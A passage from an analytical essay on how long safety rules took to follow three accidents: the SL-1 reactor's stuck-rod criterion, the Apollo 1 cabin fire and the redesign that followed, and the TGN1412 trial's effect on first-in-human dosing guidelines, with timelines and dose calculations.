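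The SL-1 failed the one-stuck-rod rule, and this is clear even without a figure for its central rod's worth. The reactor was critical with that rod at 14 to 16 inches, so it could not have stayed below critical with the rod fully out. The board estimated that the surge required *k* to rise by a further 1 or 2% within about half a second. A single test at start-up is not enough, because the critical height can fall later. The SL-1's fell by nearly five inches in two years, bringing the reactor closer to an accident, while its fuel and rods stayed where they were.

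The rule takes its name from a different danger, a rod that fails to drop when the operators shut the reactor down. The core ends up in the same state, with one rod out and the rest in. If the central rod had stuck near the top on 23 December, the other four could not have kept the SL-1 shut down once it cooled. But the rule allows for only one stuck rod, and three rods failed to drop that day and were driven in by their motors. Even a core that met the rule could have been dangerous if its operators accepted rods in that condition.

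### Was the rule older than the accident?

Atomic Insights gives two accounts of the rule's origin on the same page. In one passage, it says the analysis of the accident led to a requirement that every reactor meet a criterion "already in use in several other reactor design programs". In another, it lists the criterion among several "new" ones that followed the accident. These accounts conflict unless "new" means new only to some reactors.

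A document from before the accident supports the first version. Alco Products' *1000 eKW Skid Mounted Reactor Design Analysis* (1959), written for another small reactor, has a section on characteristics measured in an earlier one, the APPR-1. The section lists "stuck rod position" next to control rod worth. Somebody had therefore considered a stuck rod and measured its effect by 1 February 1959, 23 months before the SL-1 accident.

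A measurement is weaker evidence than a requirement, because engineers measure many things that no rule limits. Atomic Insights names none of the programmes that supposedly used the criterion, so it remains unproven that the Navy's submarine reactors or the first civilian power stations had to meet it before 1961. The SL-1 shows that no such requirement applied to all the government's reactors. The Commission's hazards branch and its advisory committee on safety approved the design in February 1958, and the project continued after experiments later that year showed that the central rod alone could make the core critical.

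The idea behind the rule already existed, so it is hard to credit the accident with inventing it. The accident may still have spread the rule. What is Nuclear says that designers changed their principles to take account of the SL-1, and it would be odd if a fatal accident involving a single rod had not influenced them. However, the evidence for this influence is retrospective, and the Commission gave a different account of how its written criteria came about.

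### From a survey to a regulation

In its first response, the Commission "immediately surveyed" the country's 47 licensed reactors to make sure that their shutdown procedures and operating limits were safe, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory gives no date, but "immediately" suggests a lag of days or weeks. The survey was a check and did not itself set a rule. It also left out reactors like the SL-1, which belonged to the Commission and ran without a licence.

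General requirements took much longer to write. The Atomic Energy Commission was already working on design criteria when a panel reviewing the licensing process stressed that the Commission needed criteria for deciding on construction permits. The Commission sped up the work and issued a draft of 27 criteria in a press release in November 1965. It said these were largely principles its staff had already been using to judge applications.

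The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) commented on a new version of the draft in a March 1967 letter titled *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits*. In July the Commission published 70 proposed criteria and invited public comment.

| Date | Step | Time after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 1961 | The Commission's general manager appoints the investigation board | 1 day |
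| Early 1961 (no exact date) | Survey of 47 licensed reactors | Probably days or weeks |
| 10 May 1961 | The board reports, without a definite cause | 127 days |
| 27 July 1962 | General Electric issues its final report on the recovery | 570 days |
| 22 November 1965 | Draft criteria | 1,784 days |
| 11 July 1967 | Revised criteria, published for comment | 2,380 days |
| 1971 | Binding criteria | About ten years |

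The final text became Appendix A to Part 50 of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulations, which governs reactor licences. Criteria 26 and 27 are usually cited for stuck rods. In the notice introducing the appendix, the Commission explained how it would enforce the criteria. An applicant had to propose the main design criteria for its plant, and those the Commission accepted became part of the construction permit. The Commission required assurance that the finished plant met them before it would grant an operating licence.

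The rule lag is therefore about ten years for a written rule that the Commission could enforce on every applicant for a nuclear power plant of the usual kind. The practical delay may have been much shorter for a company that wanted to build a reactor in the early 1960s. If the Commission's staff already asked about stuck rods when they reviewed applications, the company had good reason to comply even without a regulation. But the Commission's account gives no date for that practice, which may have begun before the accident.

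The regulation's minimum requirements also covered only water-cooled power plants similar in design and location to those that already had permits; for other types, it offered guidance. The regulation probably would not have applied to an experimental Army reactor like the SL-1, which the Commission owned and ran through a contractor.

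## What changed in the Apollo spacecraft after the fire, and how long did it take?

The first Apollo crew did not fly until October 1968, about 20 months after the fire. NASA could still move faster than the Atomic Energy Commission, which took about ten years to issue binding criteria for other people's reactors, because NASA was changing its own spacecraft and could order the manufacturer, North American Aviation, to build it differently.

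### The test of 27 January 1967

The spacecraft was a Block I, the early version of Apollo, built to orbit the Earth. It stood on an unfuelled rocket in Florida and was due to launch on 21 February. The test was a rehearsal of the countdown up to the point where technicians would disconnect the ground cables and leave the spacecraft to run as it would in flight.

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee began climbing into the spacecraft at 1 p.m. Technicians closed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), about 2 psi above the pressure outside. Communications problems kept delaying the countdown, and the crew was still waiting at 6:31 p.m., when one of them reported a fire in the cockpit.

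NASA's Review Board never established what started the fire. Power had failed for an instant about ten seconds before the crew reported the fire, and the Board thought the most probable cause was an electric arc near the floor, to Grissom's left. The Teflon insulation on the wires resisted fire well, but a sharp edge could easily wear through it. Flames then climbed the nylon nets that kept dropped objects out of the equipment, and burning drops of nylon spread the fire.

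White's job in an emergency was to open the inner hatch, which opened inward. The 2 psi difference between the cabin and the outside air already pressed on the hatch with 288 pounds per square foot, so the crew had to let gas out of the cabin before anyone could move it. Flames probably kept Grissom from reaching the valve to do this. The Board estimated that opening it would have delayed the cabin's bursting by less than a second, because the fire was raising the pressure so fast. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report, at 29 psi or more, when the force on the hatch exceeded 2,000 pounds per square foot. About 11 seconds later the gas inside was deadly. Five men working in thick smoke got the last hatch open about five minutes after the first report, too late to revive anyone.

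NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, a label it routinely kept for tests with fuelled vehicles, certain propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or altitude chambers. No fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by, and nobody had written a procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The crew had asked to practise an emergency exit, and NASA scheduled the practice for the end of this test because the next rehearsal, with a fuelled rocket, was classed as hazardous.

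### How much oxygen was in the cabin?

How readily things burn depends heavily on the partial pressure of oxygen, which is the total pressure multiplied by oxygen's share of the gas.

| Atmosphere | Total pressure (psi) | Oxygen share | Oxygen partial pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at sea level | 14.7 | 21% | 3.1 |
| Apollo cabin in space | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Apollo cabin in the test | 16.7 | 100% | 16.7 |
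| Launch-pad mixture adopted in 1968 | 16 | 60% | 9.6 |

The cabin in the test held oxygen at more than three times the partial pressure planned for flight and more than five times that of ordinary air. Engineers had chosen Teflon insulation partly because overheated wires could melt in pure oxygen at 5 psi without starting a lasting fire. Tests showed that at 16.5 psi, sparks from an arc could ignite material several inches away. The table understates the benefit of the later mixture because nitrogen also absorbs heat without supporting combustion.

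NASA used oxygen on the ground to protect crews from the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles when the surrounding pressure drops. Breathing pure oxygen before launch removes this nitrogen. NASA had filled cabins with oxygen at about 15 psi before every crewed launch since 1960, according to testimony summarised in Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the programme. Spacecraft 012 had spent more than six hours in pure oxygen above sea-level pressure during earlier tests without a fire.

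### Warnings before the test

Before 1967, there had been three fires in pure oxygen, all in simulators. NASA officials attributed them to test equipment and procedures that a spacecraft would not use. In March 1965, Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme in Houston, and his colleagues compared pure oxygen with a two-gas mixture and judged pure oxygen safer, simpler and lighter, as long as flammable materials were kept out of the cabin. But most of the studies they relied on dealt with fires in space. American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery* recounts that Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Shea about fires on the ground in September 1966.

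On 4 January 1967, 23 days before the fire, Charles Berry, the Houston center's medical director, proposed a single programme to control toxic and flammable materials. He pointed out that each programme office had been setting its own standards, according to Apollo Explorer.

Frank Borman, the astronaut on the Review Board, later told Congress that nobody had seriously considered the added danger of fire on the ground. Paige had at least warned of it. Borman may still have been right about the people who planned the test, since neither NASA nor North American treated the test as dangerous.

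Other warnings concerned workmanship. Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American in Florida, wrote a long report alleging poor workmanship and lax inspection. The company dismissed him on 5 January 1967, after he had let his findings reach reporters. Company officials later testified that about half his charges were well founded, but a colleague who he said knew the cause of the fire denied knowing it. Baron had not predicted this accident. The summary of his charges that the Board's chairman sent to the Senate, reprinted in NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, does not mention oxygen in the cabin.

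### What the Review Board found

NASA's Deputy Administrator, Robert Seamans, appointed the Board the day after the fire. Floyd Thompson, who ran NASA's Langley Research Center, chaired it, and about 1,500 people supported its work. Technicians practised on a nearly identical spacecraft before removing each part from the burnt one, and investigators catalogued more than 1,000 items.

On 31 January a fire in an oxygen-filled chamber at an Air Force base in Texas killed two airmen. The next day, five days after the Apollo fire, NASA's Houston center ordered a halt to all its crewed tests in high concentrations of oxygen, including those run by contractors. Only the center's director could grant exceptions. In the order, the center called the halt a precaution and mentioned only the Apollo accident, but the Air Force fire may have hastened it.

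Seamans forwarded the Board's first recommendations on 25 February. The Board wanted NASA to replace combustible materials wherever possible, fire-test a full-scale mock-up, fit a hatch that opened faster, and plan for cabin fires on the pad. Engineers could therefore start work before the final report, which is dated 5 April, 68 days after the fire. The Board finished the report on 8 April and delivered it the next day.

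The Board listed six conditions that led to the disaster: a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen, combustible materials throughout the cabin, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable pipes carrying a combustible and corrosive coolant, inadequate means of escape, and inadequate arrangements for rescue. It called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and concluded that the crew never had a chance to get out. It also found many examples of poor workmanship, including a wrench socket left in the spacecraft.

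Investigators also burned a full-scale mock-up, and the fire and its pressure closely matched those of the accident. Tests on small samples had not revealed this danger. North American later conceded that neither it nor NASA had fully understood how the materials would burn together as they were arranged in the cabin.

The Board did not ask NASA to give up pure oxygen. Adding a second gas would reduce the risk of fire, but it would require equipment to control the mixture, and the Board thought that technology was far from ready. It recommended more study of a two-gas atmosphere and strict limits on flammable materials.

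### The changes to the spacecraft

A single hatch that opened outwards replaced the inner hatch and the heat-shield hatch, so cabin pressure could no longer hold it shut. NASA's *Safety*, which describes the changes to Block II, the lunar version of Apollo, gives opening times of less than seven seconds for the crew and about ten for the ground crew. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, gives five seconds. The old hatches took 90 seconds to open. The flames became intense about seven seconds after the first report of the fire, so a crew with the new hatch might just have opened it in time, though they would still have had to climb out.

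An earlier accident helps explain the old hatch design. In July 1961 the hatch of Grissom's Mercury capsule blew open after splashdown, and the capsule was lost. Designers then gave up explosive hatches and worried that any fast-opening hatch might open by accident in space. The new hatch brought that danger back, so engineers guarded against it with a mechanism and seal similar to those on the earlier Gemini spacecraft.

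A quick exit is useless in space, so NASA considered the most important change to be strict control of how much combustible material the cabin held, and where. Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials. They replaced the nylon nets that had carried the flames with aluminium coverings, and nylon Velcro with a fastener made largely of glass fibre. Anything flammable that had to stay on board went into fireproof containers.

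NASA replaced the aluminium oxygen pipes, which had soldered joints, with stainless steel pipes that had stronger, brazed joints. In the fire, oxygen and coolant lines near the floor had failed and kept feeding a small, fierce blaze after the rest of the cabin ran short of oxygen. NASA kept the coolant, a mixture of water and glycol that left a combustible residue when it leaked, but had armour fitted over the exposed soldered joints.

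An Apollo command module contained about 15 miles of wire. After the fire, engineers enclosed the cabin wiring in aluminium to protect it from knocks and wear, and used Teflon wrapping to separate power wires from the others in a bundle. They also added circuit breakers and lowered the capacity of some existing ones. The physical protection probably did more to prevent an electrical arc, the suspected cause of the fire, because the Board had found that no practical circuit breaker acts fast enough to prevent one.

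The crew also got three oxygen masks with an independent supply, to protect them from smoke, and a fire extinguisher whose nozzle fitted into ports in the panels. According to the chronology on Apollo Explorer, the Houston center's engineering director, Maxime Faget, reported in April 1968 that none of the automatic fire detectors his staff had investigated met the requirements.

NASA reclassified every ground test in pure oxygen as hazardous. In its response to the Board's recommendations, NASA (1968) reported that it also required emergency training for test teams and firefighting and rescue equipment at the launch pad. During hazardous tests, staff would watch the cabin by television and monitor medical data from all three astronauts; in the fatal test they had recorded such data only from White. Under these rules, the January 1967 test would have counted as hazardous even though the rocket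 was unfueled.

### The slow decision about the launch pad

NASA took more than a year to decide what gas should fill the cabin before launch. In May 1967 it listed the optional use of air among its proposed changes. In September the Houston center set up a board under its director, Robert Gilruth, to oversee flammability tests. American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade* records that the center had completed 38 tests by 7 January 1968. Later that month, a year after the fire, NASA was still telling the Senate that it would change to air on the pad only if the tests showed a need.

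Its objection was that a mixed gas carries risks of its own. If the cabin lost pressure quickly, astronauts who had been breathing nitrogen could get the bends. Ordinary air also contains too little oxygen for the lower pressure of flight. If the cabin kept the same mixture as its pressure fell to 5 psi, the partial pressure of oxygen would be:

- with air, 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 psi, about a third of the sea-level value;
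- with 60% oxygen, 0.60 × 5 = 3.0 psi, almost the sea-level value.

Fire burns less fiercely in a mixture of 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen than in pure oxygen on the ground, and the mixture remains breathable on the way up. At launch, the astronauts wore sealed suits and breathed pure oxygen from a separate circuit, which protected them from the bends. The spacecraft then gradually vented the mixture and replaced it with oxygen, until the cabin was about 95% oxygen after four to six hours. According to Apollo Explorer, using the mixture required no structural changes to the spacecraft.

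A second series of tests began in mid-January 1968, mainly with the 60/40 mixture, and a third confirmed the results. On 4 March, Gilruth's board unanimously recommended using the mixture on the pad and keeping pure oxygen at about 6 psi for flight, according to Apollo Explorer. The design certification board agreed on 7 March, and NASA's Administrator, James Webb, confirmed the decision on 12 March. Headquarters gave the instruction orally, then put it in writing on 2 April, 431 days after the fire. The written instruction covered prelaunch checks and crewed chamber tests at every site.

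Two fire experts, one a former member of the Review Board and the other a former consultant to it, examined the results on 16 April. They called the mixture a reasonable compromise between the risk of fire, the crew's health and practical needs. The mixture's oxygen partial pressure was still about three times that of air. According to NASA's *50 years ago, on the way to the Moon* (2018), the cabin pressure stayed slightly above atmospheric so that outside air could not leak in and alter the mixture.

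The lunar module, the separate craft for landing on the Moon, got different treatment. On 22 April George Low, who had replaced Shea after the fire, recommended filling it with pure oxygen at launch. Nobody would be inside, little of the electrical equipment that could start a fire would be on, and inert nitrogen would surround the craft.

| Date | Step | Days after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1967 | Stop order on crewed tests in concentrated oxygen | 5 |
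| 25 February 1967 | First recommendations | 29 |
| 5 April 1967 | Date on the Review Board's report | 68 |
| By 30 January 1968 | All tests in pure oxygen count as hazardous | At most 368 |
| 7 March 1968 | Certification board accepts the 60/40 mixture | 405 |
| 2 April 1968 | Written instruction on the mixture | 431 |
| 4 April 1968 | New hatch flies on Apollo 6, without a crew | 433 |
| October 1968 | Apollo 7, the first flight with a crew | About 620 |

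The rule lag is about 620 days, counted from the fire to the first crewed flight with the full set of changes. For the launch-pad gas mixture alone, it is at most 431 days.

George Mueller, head of NASA's human spaceflight office, estimated in 1969 that the accident had added $410 million to the direct cost of Apollo, mainly for modifying the spacecraft, and delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. Measured from the planned launch in February 1967, the delay was closer to 20 months. The programme as a whole lost less time than that, because the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket and the mission simulators were also behind schedule and the delay let them catch up.

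### How much was new?

NASA and North American were well advanced in building Block II when the fire happened, so they could add the safety changes to that spacecraft. NASA told the Senate that the Block II design already included many of the changes the Board recommended. This could mean the fire only sped up improvements that were coming anyway.

A list that NASA gave Congress in May 1967 separates changes planned before the fire from those proposed after it, at least for the system that supplied oxygen and cooling. According to the copy on Apollo Explorer, engineers had already planned larger radiators, a second coolant loop and a rearranged control unit. The proposals made after the fire included steel oxygen pipes, armoured joints, shields over the plumbing, breathing masks and the replacement of certain materials. Most of the earlier changes would have helped the spacecraft reach the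 Moon but done little against a cabin fire.

The new hatch is harder to credit to the fire. Research on making it easier to get in and out of the cabin was already under way, and *Tragedy and Recovery* seems to include the single hatch among improvements planned before the accident. The fire probably brought the hatch forward and made quick opening a requirement. Berry had also proposed controlling flammable materials on 4 January, before the fire, but NASA adopted its strict limits only after the fire had killed three men.

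### Fixes and lasting rules

The hatch, the steel pipes and the new fabrics made one type of spacecraft safer. NASA could require its contractor to use them, but people designing other vehicles were under no obligation to do so. The instruction of 2 April 1968 also covered only the Apollo command module. The reclassification of tests applied more widely, to any NASA test in pure oxygen, whatever the spacecraft. Because it was a rule of the agency that ran or paid for the tests, it was binding only within NASA's own programmes.

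NASA also changed who was responsible for safety. It set up an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the office that ran the flights, to review design, manufacture, testing and flight at headquarters and the field centers. Industrial safety offices at each center now reported directly to its top management. These offices could look for dangers that the Review Board had not been asked about, and could do so before an accident happened.

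NASA already had a procedure for investigating major failures before the fire. A management instruction of April 1966 allowed the Deputy Administrator to set up an independent review, so Seamans could appoint the Board within a day. Under the instruction, he was to choose NASA officials, and many reporters doubted that the agency could investigate itself fairly. Seamans also appointed outsiders, including an Air Force safety officer and, a few days later, an explosives expert from the Bureau of Mines. North American's chief engineer for Apollo was one of the original members but became a consultant.

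## How did TGN1412 change the first dose given to humans?

Tests on monkeys failed to show how TGN1412 would affect humans, just as NASA's tests on small samples had failed to show how a whole cabin would burn. The monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher, relative to body weight, than the trial dose that put six healthy men in intensive care.

### An antibody that switches on T cells

TGN1412, from the German company TeGenero, is an antibody, a protein that binds to one particular target. Its target is CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally becomes active when its main receptor recognises something foreign, and CD28 supplies a second signal. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", meaning it could activate T cells through CD28 alone, with nothing foreign present.

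In animal experiments, antibodies of this type mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. TeGenero hoped TGN1412 would do the same in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. Pharmafile's *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials* (2006) also lists a form of leukaemia among the diseases the company hoped to treat.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) points to a weakness in this reasoning. Most human T cells carry CD28, so targeting it did not explain why the antibody should favour regulatory T cells. The evidence that it did favour them came from rodents. The working party thought the failure to explore this surprising preference might be the root cause of what went wrong.

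### Six men in one hour

Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, carried out the trial on 13 March 2006 in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six men were to receive TGN1412 and two a saltwater placebo. The first infusion began at 8:00 a.m. and the others followed ten minutes apart, with the sixth man to get the antibody receiving it at 9:00. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

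*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describes what happened next. Five of the six developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. They were having a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, rose from 2.8 to about 1,760 picograms per millilitre in the first hour and to about 4,680 by the fourth. The men's blood pressure fell, their lungs and kidneys began to fail, and they went to intensive care 12 to 16 hours after the infusion. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. All six survived, though the most seriously ill man suffered tissue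 death in his fingers and toes.

Staff dosed the men ten minutes apart, too soon to learn from the first man's reaction. Even if he was the first to get a headache, it began no earlier than about 8:50, when four men had received the antibody and the fifth was due. A two-hour gap would probably have limited the harm to one man. Blood tests could not have warned staff either, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples and the results did not arrive while the men were deteriorating.

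Before approving the trial, the ethics committee received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper describing the risk of a cytokine reaction, the type that later occurred, as low but not excluded. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the interval between doses or asked how Parexel had prepared for such a reaction. Investigators later found that Parexel had followed the approved plan and that there was nothing wrong with the batch, so the plan itself was at fault.

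### From 50 mg in a monkey to 0.1 mg in a man

TeGenero based the first dose on the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm. Sims sets out the arithmetic in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. She worked at the drug company AstraZeneca and belonged to a task force that the British industry set up after the trial.

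1. The NOAEL in monkeys was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. According to the review *TGN1412*, the monkeys had received this dose weekly for four weeks.
2. Pharmacologists usually convert an animal dose to a human one by body surface area. Small animals have more surface for each kilogram, so the human equivalent is lower. For these monkeys the conversion means dividing by about 3.1, which gives 16 mg/kg.
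3. A safety factor of at least 10 allows for differences between species and between people. It brings the limit down to 1.6 mg/kg.
4. TeGenero went further and used a factor of 160, which gives 0.1 mg/kg.

TeGenero was cautious by the standards of this method. But every step depends on the monkeys' response, and a safety factor protects people only if it is larger than the difference in sensitivity between monkeys and humans. Sims notes that nobody had adjusted the calculation for differences in how strongly the antibody bound or acted in the two species.

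### The same dose calculated from the receptor

The alternative is to start from the MABEL, or minimal anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans. For an antibody, one way to estimate it is to calculate what share of its receptors a dose would occupy. If *C* is the concentration of unbound antibody and *K*d is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, then:

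occupied share = *C* / (*C* + *K*d)

Sims calculated the share of receptors occupied in a 70 kg man given 7 mg of the antibody. The dose mixes with about 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of the blood. The antibody has a molecular weight of 150,000, so its concentration is 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM). Each millilitre of blood holds about 1.9 million T cells, with some 150,000 CD28 receptors each. Sims gives the receptor concentration as 0.95 nM, which is consistent with 5 litres of blood containing 2.5 litres of plasma. *K*d is 1.88 nM. At equilibrium, 0.86 nM of antibody is bound to receptors and about 17.8 nM is unbound, so the share of receptors occupied is 17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88), or 90%.

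Sims suggested keeping receptor occupancy below 10% for a drug that switches on T cells, though 90% may be a sensible starting point for one that blocks a receptor. At 10% occupancy, the unbound concentration is *K*d/9, or 0.21 nM. Adding the 0.095 nM bound to receptors gives a total of 0.30 nM, which corresponds to a dose of 0.0016 mg/kg. Sims put the starting dose at about 0.001 mg/kg, which gives 6% occupancy by the same equation.

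She based a second estimate on a laboratory experiment published in 2003, three years before the trial. In that experiment, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A dose of 0.25 mg, or roughly 0.003 mg/kg, would produce that concentration in a man's plasma, although nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength.

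| Basis for the first dose | Dose (mg/kg) | Dose for a 70 kg man | CD28 occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAEL with a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 | 112 mg | Over 99% |
| Dose given on 13 March 2006 | 0.1 | 7 mg | 90% |
| MABEL from human T cells in the laboratory | About 0.003 | 0.25 mg | About 20% |
| MABEL from receptor occupancy | About 0.001 | 0.07 mg | About 6% |

The men therefore received about 100 times the dose that would have been set from receptor occupancy, and the usual method would have allowed 1,600 times that occupancy-based dose. The occupancy figures are estimates. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports laboratory measurements of about 45 to 80% at the dose the men received, whereas the official expert group had calculated 86 to 91%. Even the lowest measurement is more than four times Sims's limit.

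A low first dose does not make a drug safe because, as Sims pointed out, a trial that keeps raising the dose will eventually reach the range in which the drug acts. Starting low gives doctors a chance to see a mild version of the reaction first, if the steps are small enough. She suggested splitting a dose over three days, for instance into 10%, 30% and 60%, and using the results from each group of volunteers to set the next dose.

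### Why the animals gave no warning

In November 2005, four months before the trial, the Academy of Medical Sciences warned in a report that a drug can be so selective for its human target that it has little effect in the animals used to test it. The Academy said this was true of most monoclonal antibodies (antibodies made as identical copies), a class that includes TGN1412. Several of the UK regulator's staff had contributed to the report in a personal capacity.

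It took years to find out why this antibody had not harmed the monkeys. By the time of its interim report in July 2006, the government's expert group had concluded that the antibody caused the storm by acting on its intended target, but it was still unclear why the animal studies had missed this, and tests were continuing, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. British researchers repeated the standard tests with antibody recovered from the trial and again saw no sign of danger. They published early results in 2007. By December 2008 they had a laboratory test that could have predicted the reaction, Mayor (2008) reported in the BMJ in *Researchers refine in vitro test that will reduce the risk*.

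The explanation based on monkey T cells came in 2010. Effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to a threat the body has met before, carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys TeGenero used. The antibody could therefore activate these cells only in people. This explanation may be incomplete. The review *Living in LALA land?* adds that activating the cells also required the antibody's other end, the Fc region, to attach to its own receptors, and suggests that researchers have underestimated this part of the mechanism.

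The European guideline took effect in September 2007, before the test and the explanation from monkey cells. It depended on neither, because the trial had already shown that animal results can be misleading, which was enough to justify a lower first dose and longer intervals.

### The British rule and the European guideline

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) suspended its authorisation for the trial the next day. In interim findings published on 5 April, it attributed the reaction to an "unpredicted biological action of the drug", as quoted in The Scientist's *UK drug trial effects were unpredicted*.

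The MHRA also announced that it would not authorise a first-in-human trial of any monoclonal antibody, or of any other new molecule that acts on the immune system in a new way, without extra expert opinion on whether the effects of TGN1412 might recur, according to Science|Business' *Agency orders probe into clinical trials procedures*. The Royal Statistical Society dates the policy from 1 May. The policy also covered approved trials that had not yet begun. The agency found six studies, approved or awaiting approval, and their sponsors agreed to suspend them.

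The new condition was binding because a sponsor needs the agency's authorisation to begin a trial. It came at most 49 days after the accident, but it only required a second opinion and gave no guidance on how to choose a dose.

| Date | Step | Days after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2006 | The MHRA suspends the trial | 1 |
| 5 April 2006 | Interim findings | 23 |
| 1 May 2006 | Extra expert opinion required in the UK | 49 |
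| 25 July 2006 | Interim report of the expert group | 134 |
| 7 December 2006 | Final report of the expert group | 269 |
| 22 March 2007 | European draft guideline | 374 |
| 1 September 2007 | European guideline takes effect | 537 |

Ministers appointed Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to lead the expert group. The final report of the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), usually called the Duff report, is dated 30 November and was published a week later with 22 recommendations. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the interim version had already proposed giving the first dose to one person alone, then waiting long enough for a reaction to appear before dosing anyone else. For drugs that affect the immune system, the group thought it might be better to begin with patients than with healthy volunteers.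 It also wanted developers to talk to the regulator earlier, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

The group took the idea of MABEL dosing from the industry task force that Sims belonged to. Sir Colin Dollery, who co-chaired the task force, said that its proposals were mostly clarification and that existing guidance already addressed every major safety issue. He pointed to tens of thousands of such trials without a major incident, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. That record came mainly from conventional chemical drugs. The MHRA reviewed its approvals since May 2004 and found 40 first-in-human trials of monoclonal antibodies. Even if none of them had led to a serious accident, 40 trials would have been too few to rule out a 7% risk of one in each trial.

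European regulators decided to write a guideline on first-in-human trials after reviewing the reactions to TGN1412, according to the European Medicines Agency's *‘First-in-man’ clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* (2007). The draft covered "potential high-risk" products. The final version dropped this category and asks sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to identify and plan for the risks of any new drug, according to PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* (2007).

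Under the guideline, sponsors of drugs with uncertain risks should calculate a first dose from both the MABEL and the NOAEL, and use the lower one unless they can justify the higher. They should give the drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. How long they wait depends on how soon a reaction might appear. Before the trial starts, they should also write into its plan which findings would stop the trial or prevent a higher dose.

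The agency's announcement states that its guidelines are "not binding", although the review *Beyond Body Weight* describes MABEL dosing as mandatory for high-risk biological drugs. Sponsors may depart from the guidelines if they can justify it. In practice, they have to convince a national regulator, which decides whether the trial may go ahead, so the guidelines carry more weight than ordinary voluntary advice.

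The text dates from after the accident and mentions it, but its main ideas were older. In American guidance of July 2005, the last step in choosing a first dose was to adjust for the dose at which the drug becomes active. A textbook published the same year discussed how to leave enough time between dosing one volunteer and the next. The accident made regulators write these ideas down as steps that sponsors should take or explain why they had not.

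### A death in Rennes

In January 2016, eight years after the guideline took effect, the Portuguese company Bial's nerve-pain drug BIA 10-2474 killed a healthy volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France. Five more suffered serious injuries, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis in *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017).

The 2007 precautions dealt mainly with the danger seen in London, a violent reaction within hours of a first dose. In Rennes, the men who fell ill were taking the drug every day, at a higher repeated dose than any earlier group, and the first of them became ill on the fifth day. Neither a low starting dose nor an interval of hours or a day between volunteers could have prevented this, but a stopping rule could have helped. The first man went to hospital in the evening, and staff gave the others in his group another dose the next morning. A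 rule that halted dosing whenever a participant went to hospital would have spared them at least that dose.

The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on the draft guideline* (2007) includes a warning about a gap like this from the European Clinical Research Infrastructures Network. The network wanted the agency's experts to agree on the causes of earlier accidents in London, Miami and Dublin, then check whether the guideline addressed them. It thought most of the recommendations would not have prevented those accidents. This is too harsh about London, where a longer interval and a lower dose would each very probably have reduced the harm. But because the guideline was fitted to the London accident, it was less useful in Rennes, where the accident took a different form.

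The 2007 text dealt with trials in which each volunteer takes a single dose and later groups take larger ones. By 2016, sponsors had begun to combine single doses, repeated doses and tests with food in one plan. The agency gave this as its reason for revising the text, in a statement quoted by Applied Clinical Trials. Van Bael & Bellis say the Rennes trial prompted the revision. Both explanations can be true, because combined plans make it easier to start repeated doses before anyone has fully studied the results of single ones.

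The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect on 1 February 2018, about two years after the death. It has separate sections on raising the dose, the maximum dose, and the move from single to repeated doses. Sponsors should give a scientific reason for each dose increase and the highest exposure they plan to reach. They should use results from volunteers already treated to decide whether to continue dosing and whether to begin the next part of a combined trial. The agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) also describes guidance on reviewing safety data as they come in and on how adverse events should trigger the stopping rules.

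The limit on the maximum dose is most relevant to Rennes, because the harm came at the top of the dose range. It requires sponsors to state in advance how much drug they need, whereas the 2007 precautions focused on keeping the starting dose low. As of August 2026, the agency's page on *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still listed the 2017 revision as the current version.

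### Does the caution cost too much?

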